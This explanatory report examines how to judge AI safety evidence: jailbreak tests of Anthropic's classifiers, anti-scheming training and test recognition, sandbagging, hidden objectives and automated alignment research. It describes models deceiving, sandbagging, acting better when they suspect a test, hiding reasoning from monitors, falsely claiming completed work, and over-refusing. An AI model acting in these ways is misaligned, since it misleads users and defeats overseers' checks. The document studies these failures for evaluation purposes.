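Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures as successes on one system, but recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on the other. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which in an on/off test means checking answers from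 both conditions.

When few attacks succeed, failed attacks wrongly counted as successes can account for much of the measured success rate. If Anthropic's judge correctly labelled 90% of successes but mislabelled 3% of failures as successes, a measured rate of 4.4% would correspond to a true rate of only 1.6%, and the classifiers would be more effective than the measurement suggested.

The judge could also undercount successes. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it is a language model, so it might misgrade an answer disguised well enough to pass them. If the judge missed half of the successes that got past the classifiers and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be almost 9%. Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model turn disguised answers into plain English before grading. After the public demonstration, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1%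 of submissions, and that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes.

It is harder to establish whether the judge's score reflects real danger. The judge compares an answer with a list of details that an unguarded model typically provides. Sharma and colleagues found that this approach had difficulty separating general knowledge from usable instructions, and that very long answers could score well because of their length. They believe that many high-scoring answers in the prototype test were much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

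Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An answer can therefore cover the right topics and still be wrong, which matters most to the non-experts whom Anthropic is trying to stop.

### The same attacker for a comparison, the strongest for robustness

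A controlled comparison must use the same harness and attacker budget with and without the filter. The budget includes time, money, number of attempts, tools and feedback. If attackers get ten attempts against the filtered chatbot but only one against the unfiltered chatbot, the filter will look less effective than it is. A small budget can be enough to show that the filter makes a difference, but the result applies only to attackers with a similar budget.

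Evaluators can keep the attacker constant in two ways. They can send identical prompts to both systems, as Anthropic did in its automated test. This allows a paired comparison but does not let the attacker respond to the safeguard. Or they can give attackers equal resources and let them adapt to each system. This is closer to real misuse, but the prompts will differ, and the result depends more on who the attackers are.

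A claim of robustness needs to be tested against the strongest credible attack, as results for an intermediate version of the successor system show. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* in the ICLR conference listing reports that, across more than 560,000 queries, no attack obtained answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an unguarded model's. A footnote in the full paper adds that experts outside the rewards programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Published defences have often done much worse when attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attack success against two such defences rose from about 1% to above 95%.

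Total hours are a poor measure of an attacker's strength. The 4,720 hours spent on the prototype average about 26 per active participant. Cunningham and colleagues report that later tests of a similar two-classifier system produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. A well-funded group could spend many times as long.

The test should also include the software around the classifiers. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak of the prototype, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of the method, but a deployer would have to because users would still have received the dangerous text.

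### Whether the successor is safer

In the successor, an "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question, because some disguised answers look harmless on their own. To save computing, a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while answering.

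Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their own implementation of the earlier design:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities / attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Classifier cost relative to earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
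| Two-stage version | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the evidence that it is more robust is weak. The earlier design and the final version had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the final version received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of the 14 in the final version. The evidence that it is more robust than the two-stage version is even weaker, because a split at least as favourable to the final version would occur by chance about half the time.

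Even these calculations assume that queries are independent, which they are not. The final test had about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones.

Other things also changed between the tests. The earlier design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange and two-stage versions protected Opus 4, and the final version protected Sonnet 4.5. From the two-stage version onwards, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Higher rewards might attract better attackers, but free queries might encourage more careless attempts and so lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection,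 but this does not rule out effects from the other changes.

The case that the final version needs less computing is much stronger, because it uses only 3.5% of what the earlier classifiers used. A laboratory could reasonably adopt it to save computing even if it were no more robust than the two-stage version. To justify the replacement, the laboratory would need to show that the final version was not meaningfully less robust, and one vulnerability is too few to establish that precisely.

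### Harmless requests lost

Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier in their laboratory comparisons to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared how many attacks each one missed. This kept classifiers from looking better just because they were stricter. On real traffic, however, the final version refuses more than the two-stage version, so some of its apparent extra robustness may come from being stricter.

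Anthropic's summary of the successor reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals caused by classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the final version flagged over a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A conversation can contain several queries, so a rate per conversation will usually be higher than a rate per query. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the earlier design, 0.073%, is a better baseline, and the drop from it is about a third. Neither 0.073% nor 0.05% is strictly a rate of over-refusal, since some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous.

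Anthropic also described the original 0.38-point increase, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations, as not statistically significant. If Anthropic ran the classifiers over the same conversations, as it did in a separate test of chemistry questions, the classifiers could add refusals but not remove any. Nineteen refusals added and none removed would then be clear evidence of a small increase, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

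The effect also varies widely between users around the average. In the chemistry test, Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them without the classifiers, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU. If the pharmacy chain were considering such a filter, the chemistry figures would be more relevant to its customers than the Claude.ai average.

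### What a laboratory weighs

A laboratory deciding whether to adopt the classifiers has to weigh refused requests, cost and delay against the harm the classifiers prevent. Over a million conversations, a 0.38-point increase means about 3,800 additional refusals. The prototype would have refused about 440,000. The laboratory cannot calculate the benefit in the same way, because it doesn't know how many attempts to get help with weapons those conversations contain or how many of the attempts would lead to harm.

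Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical weapons project of 50 steps. They assume that a person with help from an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the classifiers in place, they assume the person gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and, for the rest, a partial answer that gives a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

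The model shows why blocking only some answers might still be very valuable, but its result depends on the steps being independent and on a single failure ending the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could recover from some errors by asking further questions, which would make the benefit smaller. The model is a reason to take partial protection seriously, but a laboratory could not use its result as an estimate in a cost-benefit calculation.

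The enhanced 2025 classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic calculated this from its public prices and the average length of 1,000 exchanges, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Input made up about 97% of the text the classifiers read, so the 23.7% figure could be quite different for a service with short questions. For the successor, Anthropic reports an added cost of roughly 1% on Opus 4 traffic, although the 0.05% refusal rate comes from Sonnet 4.5. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

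Reducing delay weakens protection somewhat. Sharma and colleagues had a more accurate way to build the output classifier, but chose one that made it simpler to show answers as Claude wrote them. When the classifier stops an answer partway through, the user has already seen some of it. Among 10,000 answers to automated attacks, the researchers found 117 that it stopped only after harmful information had appeared. A laboratory could avoid this by checking whole answers before showing them, but every user would then have to wait.

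### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could test some of these claims. Anyone could attack the public demonstration, although Anthropic decided which successful jailbreaks counted as universal. The 2025 paper includes the chemical-weapons constitution and some of the classifiers' instructions, so another laboratory could build a similar filter and see whether the method works for its own model. This would not test Anthropic's system. Outsiders can also send the public chemistry questions to Claude and count the refusals, but the filters in use may have changed since the paper.

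Outsiders can check only part of the cost estimate, because the formula and prices are public but the average lengths come from Anthropic's traffic. Every refusal rate on real traffic, from the prototype's 44% to the successor's 0.05%, also depends on data that only Anthropic holds, as do the estimates of attackers' hours, which are based on usage logs. Anthropic has good reason to keep its users' conversations private.

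An independent evaluator could work within that limit by examining a random sample of flagged conversations under confidentiality and reporting how many were harmless. The acknowledgements in the 2025 and 2026 papers list several outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, that attacked versions of the system. But a deployer can't learn from an acknowledgement how much access the testers had or how often they succeeded.

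Of these results, over-refusal is the easiest for a deployer such as the pharmacy chain to measure itself. It can run the filter on a few thousand harmless questions from its customers. Protection against weapons-related misuse is much harder to check, because the chain has neither expert attackers nor an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

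## Before-and-after tests when a model can tell it is being tested: anti-scheming training

Evaluators who test a model's honesty have to disguise the test, because a model that recognises it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that two OpenAI models deceived about 30 times less often in tests after anti-scheming training. Some of the drop may have come from the models recognising the tests.

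### What the training teaches

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured covert actions instead, because the researchers did not think current models scheme in a sustained way. It defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. A pharmacy chatbot would take a covert action if it knowingly told a customer it had checked for drug interactions when it had not.

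The training uses deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The first principle is "No covert actions or strategic deception, directly or indirectly." Others require the model to share its reasoning and intentions with people, and to refuse and report the problem if it cannot follow the principles.

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes the training steps in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers first gave the model the principles along with each task and recorded its reasoning and actions. They kept the examples in which it behaved well and cited the principles, then trained it on these examples with the principles removed from the prompt. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward good actions, ignoring the reasoning to avoid teaching the model to write whatever a grader would like.

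The training tasks were all of one narrow kind, in which a rule made the goal impossible to reach honestly and the right response was to decline openly. A model could have scored full marks by declining every task, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that had an honest solution.

### How far covert actions fell

The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models already in public use, and compared each with its original. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments (simulated situations with instructions, files and tools). Different researchers had built these tests independently of the training tasks, and the tests covered other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). OpenAI also ran Chat Deception, an internal test that uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic.

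| Test | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in production-like chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the differences in the first two rows. Even with only one run in each of 180 environments, the original o3 would have taken about 23 covert actions and the trained version about one. A lucky training run is also an unlikely explanation, since two models improved by the same proportion.

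Six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged action and counted only cases in which the model had clearly written that it would deceive. This keeps honest mistakes out of the count, but it could favour the trained models. The first stage of training selected examples partly for their reasoning, so a trained model might still deceive but state its intentions less openly. The strict count would then fall further than deception did. Hobbhahn's rough estimate is that a looser count would about double every figure. If that holds both before and after training, the relative reduction would be about the same.

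### Better behaviour or better recognition

A model could do well in both the training and the tests by learning not to deceive, or by learning to spot tests of deception and be honest in those. Either would produce a rate of 0.4%, but only the first would help a deployer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may therefore confound the before-and-after comparison.

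The researchers searched the models' reasoning for explicit statements such as that the task was a test of honesty. By Hobbhahn's account, these roughly doubled in o3, to about 5% of samples. An increase this small cannot explain much of the drop. If a is the share of samples with awareness, u the covert action rate without it and v the rate with it, then

overall rate = (1 − a)u + av

If awareness rose from 2% to 5% and models never took covert actions when aware (v = 0), the overall rate of covert actions would have fallen only from 13% to about 12.6%. For recognition alone to reduce the rate to 0.4%, the trained model would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests, nearly always without writing that it had.

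It is hard to rule out that a model recognised a test without writing so, which makes it useful to know how strongly recognition affects behaviour. Comparing samples with and without voiced awareness does not isolate this effect. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 took covert actions less often where it voiced awareness, but differences between environments explained the pattern. Some environments may be both easy to recognise as tests and unlikely to provoke deception.

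In the anti-scheming study, the researchers therefore took samples in which the model had written that it was being tested, removed those passages from its reasoning, and had it continue until it produced reasoning without them. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. They then inserted statements of test awareness into reasoning that had none, and the rate fell from 24% to 18%. These rounded figures come from Hobbhahn's talk. He calls the first pair "eval awareness", but the context indicates that he means covert actions. OpenAI reports changes in the same directions.

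Recognising a test reduced covert actions by between a quarter and a half in these experiments. An effect of that size could not produce a 97% drop, even if the trained model recognised every test. But the training might have strengthened the effect by teaching the model to be honest specifically when it suspects a test. Editing the written reasoning also does not remove a suspicion that the model never wrote down. Hobbhahn concludes that recognition very probably cannot explain the whole drop but explains some of it. He does not explain why adding test awareness to the reasoning lowered the rate to 18% rather than zero.

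Test recognition also increases without any anti-scheming training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied a stage of o3's original training that aimed only at capabilities. The rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, but in many of the environments they examined, misaligned actions stayed at a similarly high level or increased. This is some evidence that recognising a test does not make a model behave well unless it has also learnt that the test rewards good behaviour.

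In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that training stage and o3's release. Reasoning about grading and oversight, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had begun to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

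The drop may be smaller in production-like chats because models recognise them as tests less often, which would weaken training that worked partly through recognition. The difference could also arise because Chat Deception uses a different method and measures a different kind of behaviour, such as claiming to have improved a user's code without having done so. OpenAI warns against comparing the two reductions directly and says it does not fully understand why the Chat Deception reduction was smaller.

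### GPT-5.5 and the sandbagging test

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model might do this if, for example, it learns that a high score could lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly in the main test, even though Apollo had given it an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

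The model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness of being tested in 52% of the samples with an incentive to underperform, and in none of the counterfactual samples without one. Some of the reasoning identified the test as a sandbagging or deception evaluation. The incentive appears to have made the test recognizable, which is difficult to fix because a sandbagging test requires such an incentive.

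Voiced awareness cannot explain the good result, though awareness that the model did not write down might. Only 0.4% of answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model answered more than 99% of those samples correctly. In its playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI treats the result as reassuring but advises against reading too much into it, and recommends that evaluators report both the behaviour and the signs of awareness.

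Test awareness casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. In the same round of tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. If a model behaves badly even when there may be signs of a test, a deployer has good reason to expect similar behaviour elsewhere. But *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models sometimes misbehave in tests to play along with what researchers seem to expect.

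Rates of test awareness are difficult to compare. The GPT-5.5 card reports moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 22.1% of Apollo's samples. Forkast, a news site, gives figures from Apollo's tests of 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different tests or scoring rules. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that it recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

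### Tests built from real use

Telling a model that it is talking to real users is the simplest way to make a test more realistic, but does not work well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models that were told this still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

A more promising approach is to start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They counted misbehaviour in the answers to forecast how often it would occur after release, then checked the forecasts against real traffic once the model was out.

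To see whether these simulations looked real, they asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. They also searched the answering model's own reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test:

| | Classified as a test | Voiced awareness of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
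| Conventional scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% |

The first column suggests that a model can recognise far more tests than it mentions. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming samples, but when asked, it could identify nearly all of them as tests. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the rate of unprompted recognition probably lies between the two figures.

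The forecasts were useful but not precise. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. It did better where behaviour had changed by at least half, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. Its worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, some of which they have since fixed.

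A larger limitation for research on scheming is that a model rarely has much to gain from deception in ordinary chats. The method also replays only one answer at a time, and the main study excluded business customers and coding agents. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a language model simulated the responses of software tools. When the simulating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, another model could no longer reliably tell the simulated work from real work, and picked the simulation as real 49.5% of the time.

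OpenAI has since compared two of its models on simulated coding work based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor that raised the flags relied on that reasoning, some of the reduction may come from misbehaviour being harder to detect. Transformer reports that Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than Sol did on conventional tests, and that Apollo saw this as a serious limit on what its own results could show. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

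Other researchers try to make staged tests more convincing, which preserves the temptation to deceive. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) combines two techniques. The software that simulates the situation drafts several versions of each step, asks a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and uses the best one. For programming tasks, the researchers also run the model in the kind of harness it would have in real use. Each technique made the tests more realistic, and using both worked better than either alone.

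A staged test still needs to be compared with real use. The UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, for *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). These records help show whether a model becomes suspicious because of the task or because of the artificial surroundings. If the task causes the suspicion, the model would probably be suspicious in deployment too, so the test may still be a reasonable guide. Suspicion caused by the surroundings is a flaw in the test.

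### Hidden objectives

More realistic tests reduce the problem, but some researchers argue that no behavioural test can establish that a model has no hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on concealment. Let q be the share of tests that a model with a hidden objective recognises, and suppose that it behaves perfectly in those. Let p be the probability that it reveals the objective in any test that it does not recognise. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is

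(1 − p(1 − q))ⁿ

If p = 1% and a model with a hidden objective recognises none of the tests, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it takes 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. If it recognises all of them, it always passes, so more tests provide no evidence.

Evaluators therefore want q low and p high, but these goals conflict. Staged scheming tests raise p by offering strong temptations, but models easily recognise them as tests. Replayed conversations arouse little suspicion, but few give the model any reason to act on a hidden objective.

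Researchers can estimate how well a method works against hidden objectives by planting one in a model. The anti-scheming researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 in made-up scenarios, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Hobbhahn reports that the model attempted sabotage much less often afterward and tended to say so when it did. The researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 secretly. The training can therefore weaken a hidden objective without reliably removing it, although an objective that arises by accident in ordinary training may respond differently from a planted one.

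Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient for showing that a model has a certain capability and for setting limits on bias or on failures under specified conditions. They object to using it to claim that deception or hidden objectives are absent. For those claims they also want evidence from inside the model, but they accept that the methods for obtaining it are not yet mature enough to support such claims.

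The argument applies most strongly to a model that conceals its objective perfectly. The original o3 was far from that, since it often wrote down its plans to deceive. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways. A clean record is therefore some evidence of safety for a model that recognises few tests and reasons openly, but weaker evidence for a model like Astra, which mentions being tested more often and reveals less in its reasoning.

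### Using a large drop in a deployment decision

A deployer considering the trained o3 could conclude that the training greatly reduced covert actions across many simulated situations that differed from the training tasks. It could not assume that deception of its own users would also fall by 97%. The closest result is the 55% reduction in production-like chats, where the trained model still deceived in about one conversation in seven. Those conversations included prompts likely to cause deception, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

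The result is also specific to the models and set-up tested. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same surrounding software raised one model to the top score on one measure but made no difference to another model. Further training can change the result too. When the anti-scheming researchers trained their treated o4-mini further on programming, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the rate before anti-scheming training, but a deployer who fine-tunes a model should retest it.

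A supplier can make a claim like this easier to assess by reporting how often the model mentioned being tested, measured the same way before and after training, and how often it behaved badly in the samples where it did not mention this. If the improvement disappears in those samples, the model's recognition of the test is a likely explanation for it. If the improvement persists, as it did in the GPT-5.5 sandbagging test, the only remaining concern is that the model recognised the test without writing that it did.

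The pharmacy chain could also build its own test from past conversations, if privacy rules allow. It could take a few thousand, cut each off after a customer's question, and have the old and new chatbots write the next answer. Pharmacists could compare how often each chatbot falsely claims to have checked something. Williams and colleagues found that even old public chats gave rough estimates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, though recent ChatGPT conversations gave better ones.

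Such a test would not rule out a hidden objective. A chatbot that only answers questions has few opportunities to pursue one, but an agent that can change prescriptions or place orders has many more. The chain would therefore have good reason to limit such an agent's permissions and require human approval for important actions, no matter how large the drop in the supplier's tests.

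## Comparing many safety methods at once: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

To fairly compare training methods that might make a model deceive people less often, a laboratory needs to try each one on the same model, with the same budget and scoring, and then check whether the best score was due to luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with about 1,600 methods, all proposed by AI agents, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The study appears on Anthropic's blog under a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

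### How the trial worked

An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against the developer's intentions. The study covers ten such failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the researchers chose an openly available model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. These models are much smaller than those behind leading commercial chatbots, and a model that already behaves well would have less to gain.

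Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model with it, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results with each other. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the baseline was the same model without that training.

Several rules kept the comparison fair. A separate program scored each trained model, and the agents knew which benchmarks it used but never saw the test questions. The rules banned training on answers from a stronger model, because the target model might then improve just by copying them. They also excluded any method that did significantly worse than the baseline on tests of general ability, however high its safety score.

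Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not change the description to fit the result, and another AI model checked that the code matched the paper. This did not limit the number of attempts, because an agent whose method failed could write a new paper and train again. A deployer therefore needs to know how many methods a supplier tried and how it picked the one it reports, as well as when it wrote the description.

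### One score from several benchmarks

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. To put these on a common scale, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score a method closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The optimum is a score of 1, so a model that rises from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap. If a model's score falls, its closed fraction is negative.

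The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. A benchmark on which the model did not improve counts as zero, which brings the whole product to zero. The following made-up example compares two methods:

| | Baseline | Method A: score | Method A: gap closed | Method B: score | Method B: gap closed |
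|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Ordinary average | | | 50% | | 60% |
| Geometric mean | | | 50% | | 0% |

Method B has the higher ordinary average, but it doesn't improve results on the third benchmark, so it scores zero overall. This scoring rule stops an agent from winning by excelling on the easy benchmarks and ignoring the rest.

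The disadvantage is that the overall score becomes very sensitive to chance when a method's score on one benchmark is close to the baseline. The benchmarks in the study average about 200 questions. If method B got two more of 200 questions right on benchmark 3, it would close 2.5% of that gap, and its geometric mean would rise from zero to 27%. A deployer should therefore ask for the result on each benchmark. The raw scores are useful too, because closing half the gap means a rise of 30 points from a baseline of 0.40 but only 5 points from 0.90.

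The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and colleagues report 82% for deception.

A method might outperform an untrained model simply because any half-hour of training would help. For sycophancy, the researchers also ran searches limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The best methods from these searches closed 4.5% and 6.0% of the gap, depending on the data allowed, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted search. Ordinary training therefore probably explains little of the gain, although each figure comes from a single search.

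### Tests that the agents could not optimise for

For each failure, the researchers set aside one held-out benchmark, meaning one that the developers of a method cannot use while developing it. In all ten cases, the method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. If training had made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times.

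Some of the held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. For power seeking, the held-out test used new games from a collection the agents were already working on. For prompt injection, the held-out test switched from plain text to an agent using software tools. All the held-out benchmarks targeted the same cause of failure as the original ones. For example, the deception tests measure whether a model lies under pressure, and the researchers deliberately left out tests of whether it lies when instructed to. A good result on the held-out deception tests is therefore little evidence about whether a model lies when instructed to.

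The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so this is still a test among small models. For each failure, the researchers had chosen the top-ranked method with the best held-out score, and they tested the larger model on the same held-out benchmark, which gives the chosen methods a slight advantage.

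Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provides the cleanest test of the chosen methods because the researchers did not use its results to select the methods. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length.

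How much better varied greatly. Chen and colleagues give detailed audit scores for two failures, and the closed-fraction formula can put them on the same scale as the benchmarks:

| | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | Audit score before and after | Gap closed in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 → 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 → 5.7 | 28% |

The two methods score about equally well on the benchmarks. In conversations with new scenarios, one removed most of the problem, while the deception method removed about a quarter of it. The audit percentages are rough, because a drop in score from 8 to 7 may not reduce harm as much as a drop from 3 to 2, but a deployer who saw only the benchmarks would greatly overestimate how well the deception method works. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety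 organisation, and raises the same concern that the metrics agents optimise often fail to capture what the task is meant to achieve.

Working on several benchmarks at once appears essential. When the researchers gave a team of agents only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On the two other prompt-injection benchmarks the main study used for scoring, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap. Three larger experiments on jailbreaks also produced almost no average improvement on benchmarks the agents had not worked on. If the pharmacy's supplier developed its filter against one public test, a high score on that test would be weak evidence that the filter works on anything else.

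### What the capability check let through

The check on general ability compared each trained model with its baseline on school mathematics, academic knowledge and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit. A method failed the check only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the baseline's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 points for the method to fail.

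IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but such consistent falls across five models are unlikely to be chance. Passing therefore meant only that the model had not collapsed. The method for reward hacking also passed, although it lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

Anthropic nevertheless states in its summary of the study that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The paper's abstract uses the more accurate phrase "largely preserving general capability". The difference would matter to the pharmacy chain if its chatbot had to end every answer about painkillers with a fixed warning, because a model that follows instructions less reliably might omit it.

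In two further experiments, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This time the researchers also rejected any method that increased over-refusal. For the smaller model, the highest overall score was 21.6 among accepted methods and 48.0 among rejected ones. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved over-refusal. A supplier that skipped this check could have reported more than twice the improvement for a chatbot that was less willing to help.

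### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and is therefore biased upwards. Suppose that every method closes exactly 40% of the gap, but that chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. No method is better than any other, yet the best score rises with the number of attempts:

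| Methods tried | Best score, on average | The same method on a fresh test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 48% | 40% |
| 150 | 53% | 40% |

The fresh test corrects the result because the winning method is as likely to have bad luck as good luck the second time. In reality, some methods are better than others. If their true values also vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 will score about 59% on average but have a true value of about 49%, so half of its apparent lead over the average method is real.

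A fresh test needs new questions, since the old ones may have happened to suit the winner. The same applies to a deployer's own comparisons. If the pharmacy chain tries ten filters on 300 customer questions, it should test the winner on other questions it has set aside before relying on the result.

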